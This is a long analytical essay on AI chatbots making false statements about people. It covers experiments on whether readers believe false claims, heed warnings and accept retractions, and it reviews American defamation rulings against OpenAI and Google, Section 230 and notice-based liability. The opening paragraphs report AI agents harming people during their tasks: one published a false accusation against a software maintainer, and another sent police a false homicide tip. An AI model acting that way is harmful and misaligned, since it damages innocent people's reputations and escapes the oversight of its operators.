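AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the users it had contacted. Anthropic did not tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. In both cases, though, someone knew whose agent it was and could take responsibility for it, whereas Shambaugh had no operator to complain to in the first days after the attack.

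In the United States, a person in that position can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the hosting company to hand over the account's records. This works only if the records lead to a human, and an agent with its own accounts may leave few such records. The model companies are easier to find but harder to blame. When an operator switches between several models, the victim may not know which one wrote the text, and each company can say it neither chose the goal nor published the post. OpenClaw's developers can say they only supplied a tool.

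The operator is therefore the best candidate to hold responsible, whoever had the idea for the attack. The operator gave the agent its accounts and could have switched it off. Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether harm comes from bad actors with many agents or from agents that nobody supervises properly. That may be true for the victim, but a court would probably treat an operator who ordered a false accusation more severely than one who failed to foresee it.

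The six days matter under either explanation. Once the attack was in the news, the operator either knew about it and left the agent running, or was not paying attention to an agent that could publish under its own name. Volokh's argument about companies that ignore notice of a false statement seems to fit an operator who knew. An operator who was not paying attention looks careless, which may be enough for liability when the victim is a private person.

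Websites could make operators easier to find by requiring a verified human contact for every automated account. Dishonest operators would try to evade the rule, and people with good reasons for anonymity would lose some of it. Matplotlib takes a smaller step in the same direction by requiring a human to be involved in each contribution, which gives maintainers a person to talk to when they reject code.

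## Experiments on whether readers believe false claims, heed warnings and accept corrections

Companies sued over false statements, such as Google in James Keene's case, point to their warnings that AI makes mistakes. Researchers can test whether such warnings work by showing people true and false claims with and without a warning. In the experiments so far, general warnings have reduced belief in false answers slightly or not at all, while doubt stated beside a particular claim has worked better.

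### How confident readers are

Users don't normally see the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recorded these probabilities for exam and trivia questions. They showed 301 Americans the models' answers, most with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

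The models' own probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that did not reach the readers.

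Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of that gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a better chatbot would have expected more. This objection applies less to the first result, which doesn't depend on how many answers were right.

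In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, succeeding 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses. A fabricated accusation may likewise gain credibility from a date, a newspaper and a quotation, although the experiment's questions were not about private people.

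### General warnings and specific doubts

The best evidence for general warnings comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 Americans each rated 18 answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. About half the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts". The notice lowered ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering ratings of the true ones. But its effect was small, with an effect size of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the difference between true and false answers. The notice also had no detectable effect on how often people clicked "share".

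Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI before showing them false claims. According to the review, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before. A client could agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe what one wrote about Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper.

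Making the warning more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested disclaimers in small print, in bold type and as a banner on 52 people, and found no significant difference in how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. The study is too small to settle the question, and its measure is doubtful because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one.

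Readers also know little about the people they look up. People tend to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. In research summarised by Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), warnings reduced this tendency modestly. Asking people to concentrate on accuracy eliminated it, but only for subjects they already knew something about. Such a request may therefore not help Marrowby's prospective clients, who are looking her up because they know nothing about her.

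Specific statements of doubt had a much clearer effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were far less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In that subset, readers judged the models' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no chatbot was choosing its wording in this way.

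The method also depends on the model being uncertain about its false claims. In Anthropic's experiments, features for known people sometimes became active when Claude had recognised only a name. A model that has confused Tilda with Matilda Marrowby might assign a high probability to the claim about a prison sentence and present it as certain.

### How rarely people open the sources

Warnings often tell users to check important information, and the obvious way to check an AI search summary is to open a source it cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to results pages that had one.

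| What users did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Longer searches and questions were more likely to produce an Overview, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for the form of the search and individual habits. They caution that this does not prove the Overviews changed people's behaviour. They collected the results pages in April, so some Overviews may have differed from those people saw. They also counted clicks on only the first three sources.

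If the 1% rate held for searches about Marrowby, the chance that at least one of 20 prospective clients opened a source would be about 18%. People choosing a bookkeeper may be more careful or may check by searching again. The researchers, who work at the Pew Research Center, did not report separate figures for searches about people.

### When an AI calls someone a liar

Hardly any experiments have tested whether people believe an AI's accusations against a person. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. In the experiment, 373 people judged ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half of them dishonest. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"). The detector was right 89% of the time for one group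 and 54% for the other. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

People resisted the detector's accusations. When it called someone a liar, they moved an average of 19 points towards "true", but when it called someone honest, they moved only 5 points towards "lie". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved towards "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume honesty and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

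The title's word "reject" is too strong, though. The detector's accusations averaged about −25 and its favourable verdicts about +25, which makes it possible to estimate where the participants ended up:

| Detector | Participants' average after an accusation | After a favourable verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 54% of the time | −3 | +17 | 20 points |
| Right 89% of the time | −8 | +22 | 30 points |

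The first detector was barely more accurate than a coin toss, yet its verdicts shifted ratings of people's honesty by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The larger moves away from confident accusations are also partly due to those verdicts being closer to the end of the scale. Someone who settles on −5 is 5 points from a verdict of −10 but 40 points from a verdict of −45.

Participants had the accused person's own account, and the detector gave no reasons or sources. But Marrowby's clients would read a detailed accusation without her account.

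### Questions, denials and retractions

An accusation can do harm even when it is stated with doubt. "I am not sure whether Marrowby went to prison" could still worry one of Marrowby's clients. In newspaper experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1981, headlines phrased as questions about whether a person had done something wrong lowered readers' opinion of that person, as did headlines denying it. A chatbot that knows nothing about Marrowby would therefore do better to say so than to offer a hedged accusation.

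Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner has some evidence behind it. Users might likewise assume there is some evidence behind Google's search suggestion "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google's later warnings not to link Ashley MacIsaac to another man's crimes resemble the denials in the headline experiments, so they may also lower some readers' opinion of MacIsaac.

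People can keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted, which psychologists call "continued influence". *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which a news report blames a company's toxic waste for dead fish at a waterworks and then clears the company. Readers still tend to say the company should take responsibility. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect can occur even when people remember the correction, or when researchers have warned them about it beforehand.

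One explanation is that a bare retraction leaves readers without knowing what killed the fish. Supplying another cause can remove the effect. This suggests that "The person who went to prison was Matilda Marrowby, a solicitor" would correct a conflation better than "Tilda Marrowby did not go to prison", because it explains where the accusation came from. A fabrication is harder to correct this way because there is no real event behind it.

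Accusations against people may be easier to retract than claims about events. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John and then rated how likeable he was. One group read an accusation, a second read the accusation and, six statements later, a retraction, and a third read a harmless statement instead. The table compares the first two groups with the third.

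| Accusation | Drop in likability, no retraction | Drop after a retraction | Share of the drop that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Kicking his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 21% |
| Cutting down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None | 0% |

The remaining drop was statistically significant only in the dog experiment. But the same share of the damage remained in the affair experiment, where the original drop was smaller, so any remainder was harder to detect. Together, the three results are compatible with no lasting harm or with lasting harm as large as in the dog experiment.

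Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) found more consistent harm in two experiments with roughly 500 people each, reported in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. Participants read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. They rated candidates who had been accused and then cleared lower than candidates who had never been accused, both immediately and up to two days later. After a delay, they also remembered the accusations better than the refutations.

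The difference may come from what readers already suspect. Mickelberg and colleagues note that in earlier studies, retracted claims had a lasting effect when they fitted an existing belief, such as distrust of the other party's politicians. Wolf River Electric may have had this problem with customers who knew about the real lawsuits against other solar companies, since they would have easily believed the false one and perhaps struggled to forget it.

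### From newspapers and mock trials to chatbots

In the experiments on corrections, participants who were shown a retraction had read the accusation themselves, usually only minutes earlier. If a company corrects its chatbot's answer about Marrowby, people who read the old answer will probably never hear of the correction. They are like the groups that saw no retraction, where the damage was much larger. The experiments therefore show the best result she could expect from a correction.

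The innuendo findings are harder to apply to chatbots. Readers in 1981 could assume that a newspaper had some reason to ask whether a man was a criminal. Nobody has established whether people assume the same about a chatbot, and a reader who knows that its answer may be a guess has less reason to. An AI search summary that links to a real newspaper article probably gains some of the newspaper's credibility.

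Mock trials also differ from hiring because jurors have a duty to weigh the evidence, usually from both sides, and must deliver a verdict. Loconte and colleagues gave their participants a similar role. A client who reads one bad answer about a bookkeeper has no such duty and can pick another name from the list, so the participants' leniency is probably a poor guide to how clients choose whom to hire.

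Most experiments also ask people to judge accuracy, which makes them pay attention to it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people trying to complete a task seldom ask whether what they are reading is true. Readers may be more trusting outside the laboratory than these results suggest.

### Will people learn to discount errors?

People who use chatbots every day may become harder to fool. They will have seen a chatbot invent a book or get their home town wrong, and some will be just as cautious when it accuses someone. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries of an issue's benefits or harms were more persuasive to people who trusted AI more, so users who lose some of that trust may be better protected against false claims.

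But people learn from errors only if they discover them. A cook soon finds out that a recipe is wrong, whereas a client who turns Marrowby down because of a false answer hires someone else and never learns about the mistake.

As models improve, their remaining errors could also become more believable. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people followed the accurate detector more closely, including when it accused someone. A user who sees one error in 100 answers has much less reason to stay alert, but most studies cannot show how such a user would respond, because their participants see far more errors. Two thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were false, as were 30% of those in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which tests how well people judge AI answers with different kinds of supporting information.

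Overall harm can fall even if readers become more likely to believe each false claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people read false accusations by chatbots and 40 believe them. If developers cut the number of readers to 25, fewer people would be misled even if all 25 believed what they read. But the people whom chatbots still accused would be worse off, because every reader would believe the accusation. Growth in chatbot use could also push the number of people misled back up.

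A two-month experiment could test which of the two views is right. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use chatbots and give them one to use for everyday tasks. It would get 1% of its answers wrong, and the participants would discover some of the errors. Half of the participants would hire a bookkeeper from a list of fictional candidates on the first day, and the other half would do so after two months. In each half, the chatbot would make a false accusation against the best candidate to some participants. The difference between how often they and the rest of that half hired the candidate would measure how much weight participants gave the accusation.

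The accusation should lose the candidate fewer jobs after two months than on the first day if experience makes people sceptical, and more if accuracy makes them trusting. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would show how much the result depends on the error rate. The groups should start with similar levels of trust in AI. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) took the same kind of precaution in *Displacing Misinformation about Events*. When they studied innuendo about a fictional state senator, they balanced their groups on how crooked participants thought people in government were.

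By the usual statistical standards, detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the accusation's effect would take roughly 800 people in each of the four groups, far more than in any experiment described here. With even more participants, researchers could show some a general warning and others a note of doubt beside the accusation, then compare which candidates got the job.

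## Defamation rulings in American courts

In the experiments, general warnings that AI makes mistakes did little to change what readers believed. Similar warnings nonetheless helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. In 2026 judges let two lawsuits against Google continue, but neither judge decided whether Google was liable.

### Negligence and actual malice

What a plaintiff must prove about a company's conduct depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, and it soon extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means publishing a false statement while knowing that it is false or seriously doubting that it is true. The term is misleading because spite is neither required nor sufficient. An editor who detests a senator but believes a false story does not act with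 actual malice by printing it.

Plaintiffs must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, whereas most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. The Court made the test this hard because people who discuss public affairs inevitably get some facts wrong, and many would keep quiet if any mistake could ruin them. Public figures can also use their own audience to correct a falsehood.

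A limited-purpose public figure is someone who has joined a public debate. Such a person must prove actual malice only for statements connected with that debate. Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, would probably count as a private person even after the theft charge, because a criminal charge alone does not make someone a public figure. In most states she would need to prove only negligence. If nobody at the *Eastmere Courier* had read the charge properly and the paper had therefore printed that she stole the money, a jury could well call that negligent. She could prove actual malice only if someone at the paper had realised that the story was probably wrong.

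### Walters v. OpenAI

The case began with Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited the gun website AmmoLand.com. In May 2023 he asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). He also sat on the foundation's board, and Mark Walters, a radio host, was one of its spokespeople.

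Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, before the lawsuit existed. Within 90 minutes Riehl had established that ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

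Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI at summary judgment, a stage when a judge can end a case without a trial if the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She gave three separate reasons.

The first was that the output did not state facts. The test under Georgia law is whether people could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. OpenAI's terms warned that ChatGPT made mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had also just responded that it could not open the link.

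ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the document deserves more weight than the general warnings, because it was a specific reason to distrust a summary of that document. The general warnings resemble the notices that had little or no effect in experiments. A client who sees an AI search summary about Marrowby gets only a general warning and has no court papers to check the summary against. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to most of the cases that followed.

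Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after admitting that it may not be true. He argued that libel law would be very different if disclaimers were enough. His objection is generally sound, because an admission of doubt does not normally excuse a damaging rumour, but it was weaker in his case, where the only known listener had several reasons to disbelieve the rumour. Tedone (2026) adds in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that once people rely on chatbots at work every day, courts may find it harder to say that no reasonable user takes a chatbot's output as fact.

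Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters had presented no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. Cason rejected this because it would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been, and Georgia's defamation law does not impose such strict liability.

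Walters also had to prove actual malice, because he had a large radio audience and had chosen to take part in the debate about gun rights. Cason found nothing to suggest that OpenAI's staff could have foreseen the error in Riehl's chat. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, she required Walters to show that OpenAI knew the specific output was probably false, so knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up was not enough.

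The negligence ruling matters more to someone like Marrowby, who would not have to prove actual malice but would need an expert to say what a reasonable AI company does. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, worries that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard and will always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Audits partly address this problem. In OpenAI's own tests, o4-mini answered questions about people wrongly three times as often as the older o1. A plaintiff's expert could ask why a careful company would release a model that guessed so much more than an earlier one. OpenAI could reply that the newer model was smaller and cheaper, or that users had access to web search, but a jury would then have to decide whether the release was reasonable.

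The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in pretrial questioning that the output had not harmed him, which defeated the presumption of harm that usually accompanies a false accusation of crime. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia requires plaintiffs to ask for a correction first, which he had not done. Tedone thinks a similar claim would also struggle in England, where a plaintiff must show serious harm and a statement read by one person who disbelieved it would be weak evidence of that harm.

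Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the claim also failed because Riehl never passed the output on. This is probably a misreading of the ruling. Under American law, a statement counts as published if even one person other than the plaintiff reads it, and neither Loeb & Loeb nor Goldman lists lack of publication among the grounds for the ruling.

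AEI welcomes the result because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. A newspaper that reprinted ChatGPT's accusation would be easier to sue than OpenAI. But warnings cost companies much less than accuracy does, and if a disclaimer alone can defeat a claim, making a chatbot more accurate adds no legal protection. Cason's ruling on fault does reward accuracy, though a company that had already won on its disclaimer would not need that ruling.

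### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist who had already settled a similar dispute with Meta. He says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, an early Google chatbot, was making false statements about him. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he complained publicly again. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. By then, Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Google's legal department received two more complaints from Starbuck, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025.

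The lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, dated from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Nine falsely link Starbuck to sexual misconduct and four to the January 6 riot at the Capitol. Most of the others describe crimes or court orders. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI also invented sources for its claims. Google does not argue that any of the 22 are true.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), denied Google's request to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Delaware's test is unusually easy to pass, because a claim needs only to be conceivable. Federal courts require it to be plausible, which Adams describes as more than possible but less than probable. The ruling therefore does not establish that Starbuck's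 allegations are true.

Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. The complaint mentions his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who asked him about things Google's AI had told them. It also relies on the AI's statement that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Adams reasoned that if this figure was right, other people had received falsehoods about Starbuck, and it was reasonable to infer for now that some of them had received the 22 outputs. Starbuck may find this hard to prove. His lawyer accepted at the hearing that the two unnamed people would probably have to give evidence, and called that a problem for a later stage.

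Google says that Starbuck misused its tools to make them hallucinate and that he has not named anybody who was misled, according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). His lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Seventeen of the 22 outputs date from the two weeks that began two days after his second letter to the legal department. Starbuck or his lawyers could have been testing the chatbot, or they could have been recording what other users would have seen anyway. Google's records of who typed which questions should show which explanation is right.

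Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams found that it did not control the outcome. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, and she did not require a plaintiff to set out such details in a complaint. The Georgia court also asked whether Riehl believed the output, but Delaware law does not require proof of belief. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have foreseen the false statement, while Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly.

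For similar reasons, Adams would not weigh Google's disclaimers or accept their contents as established fact, as Google had asked. They were not in the complaint, and Google had not attached them to its motion. The court did not know what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. A disclaimer may still help Google later. But Starbuck also alleges that Google built its AI to defame him, and Google cited no case on whether a warning about mistakes excuses deliberate falsehood.

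Both letters to the legal department predate all 22 outputs. The court did not have the letters, so it could not tell which statements they complained about. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and that those people might have been able to act but done nothing. If Starbuck proved all of this, it would be evidence of actual malice.

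Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own "admissions". Google's AI allegedly gave the figure of 2.8 million users and said that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike politically. Google objected that Starbuck calls its AI a habitual source of falsehoods but asks the court to believe it on these two points. Adams replied that rejecting the allegations would require inferring that the AI never told the truth, and that the court could not draw inferences in Google's favour at this stage. It was at least possible that the system could examine its own design and had reported it correctly.

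That is a fair application of a very low standard, but the admissions are almost worthless as evidence. Unless Google has connected its chatbot to records of other people's conversations, the chatbot can only guess how many users received a falsehood, and an exact seven-digit answer is no more reliable than a vague one. A model's account of its own workings is also unreliable, as Anthropic's research on Claude showed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls such admissions "red herrings" and doubts that a chatbot's output is evidence of the facts. Google's server logs and internal documents would be much better evidence on both points.

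The last dispute was about harm. Google argued that Tennessee law applied, because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume damage to reputation. Adams found that this made no difference, because emotional distress counts as damage in Tennessee and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family. Starbuck also says that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. He will still have to show that Google's statements caused the distress.

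The decision also leaves open the more basic question of whether AI output can be defamatory. Google accepted that it can for the purposes of this motion, and Adams took no position.

### Keene v. Google

Keene's case is in federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of it to proceed. Google had relied on its disclaimers, according to the legal news report *Google* (Mealey's, 2026), but Durkin found a dispute over whether one had appeared. Keene is a limited-purpose public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice.

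Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, focuses on whether Google had notice of the false statements. He says that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after a further statement in June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview said he was serving a life sentence, a falsehood he had first complained about more than a year earlier. If he can prove this, the repetition will be better evidence than a new false statement, because Google could hardly claim to be unaware of the error.

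The amended complaint also covers newer statements that exaggerate Keene's real past. He did go to prison before he helped the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He objects to Overviews from July and September 2026 that called him a drug "kingpin" and linked him to gun crimes he says he was never charged with. These look more like overstatements, and Google has a better chance of defending them. American law generally forgives an inaccuracy if the gist of a statement is true. A jury might think that calling a drug dealer a kingpin does little further harm to his reputation, but Google can't make that argument about the life sentence.

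The sum Keene wants is unclear. He or she asks for at least $2,500,000 in one part of the complaint and "$250.000.000", written with full stops instead of commas, in another. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

The three rulings came at different stages of a lawsuit, which explains much of the difference between them.

| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* | *Keene* |
|---|---|---|---|
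| Stage | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before evidence | Before evidence |
| Standard | Could the evidence support a verdict for Walters? | Is the claim conceivable? | Is the claim plausible? |
| Disclaimers | Counted in OpenAI's favour | Not yet weighed | In dispute |
| Complaint to the company before the output | None shown | Alleged | Alleged for the later statements |
| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues | Part of the case continues |

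Keene's success is in one respect more impressive than Starbuck's, because the federal standard is stricter than Delaware's. But a plausible claim can still fail once the other side produces its records.

### Other lawsuits, and no damages so far

The other American cases have produced even less law. Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft would have been a good test of how courts treat a chatbot that confuses two people, but it went to private arbitration, so no court has ruled publicly on whether Microsoft was at fault. Wolf River Electric's suit, which alleges lost contracts, is back in a Minnesota state court.

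Sergii Grybniak's two suits, against Google and X, allege that the companies' AI overstated an earlier securities case against him. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that the court in that case refused to rule for Grybniak on the fraud allegations because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting anything and paid a $100,000 penalty. He says that the settlement rested on a registration rule and two rules that require only negligence, so no court found that he intended to deceive. Google and X could reply that the regulator accused him of fraud, and that an accurate report would have hurt his reputation almost as much. But readers have more reason to believe a court's finding than an accusation. Grybniak also alleges that the statements continued after he told both companies about them.

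*Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* have also brought trademark claims over material that AI falsely attributed to them, arguing that such attributions damage their brands. A trademark claim is of little use to someone like Marrowby, who has no famous trademark.

As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). The 2026 rulings for Starbuck and Keene also awarded none, and the Wolf River ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Some plaintiffs may have received money in settlements, but settlements do not set precedent.

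### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, could in principle end many of these cases early, because it bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user of a social network posts a lie about Marrowby, she can sue the user but generally not the network, even if she has complained to it. Search engines have the same protection for the pages they list.

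AI companies can argue that a language model also works with other people's information, because it learned from text that others wrote, its search summaries draw on other people's pages, and nothing appears until a user asks. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the American law firm Katten, cites *Goddard v. Google* (2009) in discussing the immunity. A federal court in California protected Google from a claim over fraudulent advertisements in that case. Google's software had suggested keywords to the advertisers, but the court regarded it as a neutral tool. A company could argue that a model that summarises whatever it finds is a neutral tool too.

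Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a company from liability only for information that came from another source, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information counts as a source. In a 2008 case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, which in a defamation case would be the falsehood.

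This reasoning gives different results for different errors. When a chatbot invents a dismissal for drinking, nobody else provided the claim, so the company has almost no argument for immunity. When it gives Tilda Marrowby the prison sentence of Matilda Marrowby, the newspaper's facts are true and the model added the false connection. The model also adds the falsehood when it overstates a report, writing "stole" where the *Courier* wrote "charged". Google would have a much better argument if the *Courier* had falsely printed that Marrowby stole the money and an Overview quoted the sentence accurately. A close paraphrase of the newspaper's error falls in between.

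If a user tells a chatbot to write that Tilda Marrowby is a thief and it does, the accusation came from the user, and the company can argue that it supplied only the wording. That argument doesn't fit an ordinary question such as "Who is Tilda Marrowby?", which contains no accusation.

None of the three rulings was based on Section 230. Google's motion against Starbuck relied on damages, publication and actual malice. Section 230 immunity could have ended the case whatever the facts, so its omission suggests that Google's lawyers doubted it would apply. They may also have had tactical reasons to leave it out, and another defendant could still raise it.

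### Volokh's argument about notice

Eugene Volokh starts from the difficulty that defeated Walters, which is that usually nobody at the company knows about a falsehood when a model first produces it. The company does know once Marrowby writes to say that the chatbot keeps calling her a convicted fraudster. If it checks, finds that she is right and lets the statement continue, it is publishing something it knows to be false. The Volokh Conspiracy applies this to Starbuck's claim that Google continued after its executives and lawyers knew of the problem. It adds that Starbuck must also show that the later outputs reached people who might have been deceived, since someone who already knows about the hallucinations and is only investigating them is, like Riehl, not deceived.

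A complaint is not proof, however. A newspaper does not act with actual malice just because the subject of a story denies it, since guilty people issue denials too. But a newspaper that rejects a denial normally has a reporter's notes or a witness to support the story. A company whose chatbot cited an article that does not exist has no such evidence, and it can find that out in minutes. The argument is therefore strongest when the chatbot invented a source or confused two people whom a date of birth would tell apart. It is weaker for a disputed overstatement like the one in Grybniak's case, which someone has to check against the court file.

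The notice argument also depends on the chatbot repeating the same falsehood. Telling a company about an invented conviction does not notify it of an affair its chatbot invents a month later. The last of Starbuck's 22 outputs concerns a shooting, and nothing in the opinion shows that the earlier letters mentioned one. He can argue that repeated accusations put Google on notice that its AI was generally unreliable about him. That knowledge is broader than the kind Cason accepted in *Walters*, but narrower than knowing that all chatbots make mistakes. The ordinary notice argument is enough for Keene's life sentence, or for a chatbot that confuses the two Marrowbys every time.

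Critics can also say that the rule would lead companies to suppress true statements. Suppose 1,000 people complain, 600 about falsehoods and 400 about accurate reports that embarrass them. If checking a complaint costs more than blocking an answer, a company that fears lawsuits will block all 1,000. The public would lose 400 accurate answers, some perhaps about people whom employers or voters have good reason to look up.

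The actual-malice rule limits this danger, because an honest mistake after a reasonable check is not actual malice. But private people need only show negligence, so the pressure to block statements about them would be greater. Courts could reduce that pressure by requiring a notice to include the exact statement, the question that produced it and some evidence that the statement is false. Marrowby could meet that requirement with a screenshot and the *Courier*'s item, while a fraudster who disliked an accurate report would have trouble finding such evidence.

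Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this in a complaint. The issue will still matter at trial, because a company that knows about a false statement may be unable to stop its model from rephrasing it.

### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice concerns what somebody knew. When the defendant is a company, American courts require the plaintiff to show that the people responsible for the publication had that knowledge. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editors. No employee wrote Google's statements about Starbuck or read them before they appeared, so there is no obvious person whose knowledge a court could examine.

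The engineers who trained the model are one possibility. They knew it would make errors, but they probably knew nothing about Starbuck, and under *Walters* general knowledge of errors is not enough. They would matter more if Starbuck could prove that someone had deliberately built in a bias against him. That would clearly be actual malice, but the only direct support in the opinion for such a bias is the chatbot's own statement.

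The people who receive complaints are a better place to look for the company's knowledge. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to the people who control the AI. Adams would not exclude the legal department before hearing any evidence, partly because managing such a system takes a team. Google's position also has a practical weakness, because an outsider cannot know which engineer is responsible for an answer, and a company could avoid knowledge just by not forwarding letters sent to its legal department. But a lawyer who receives a letter may have no power to change the model. Evidence about who read the letter, whom they told and what those people could do would be directly relevant.

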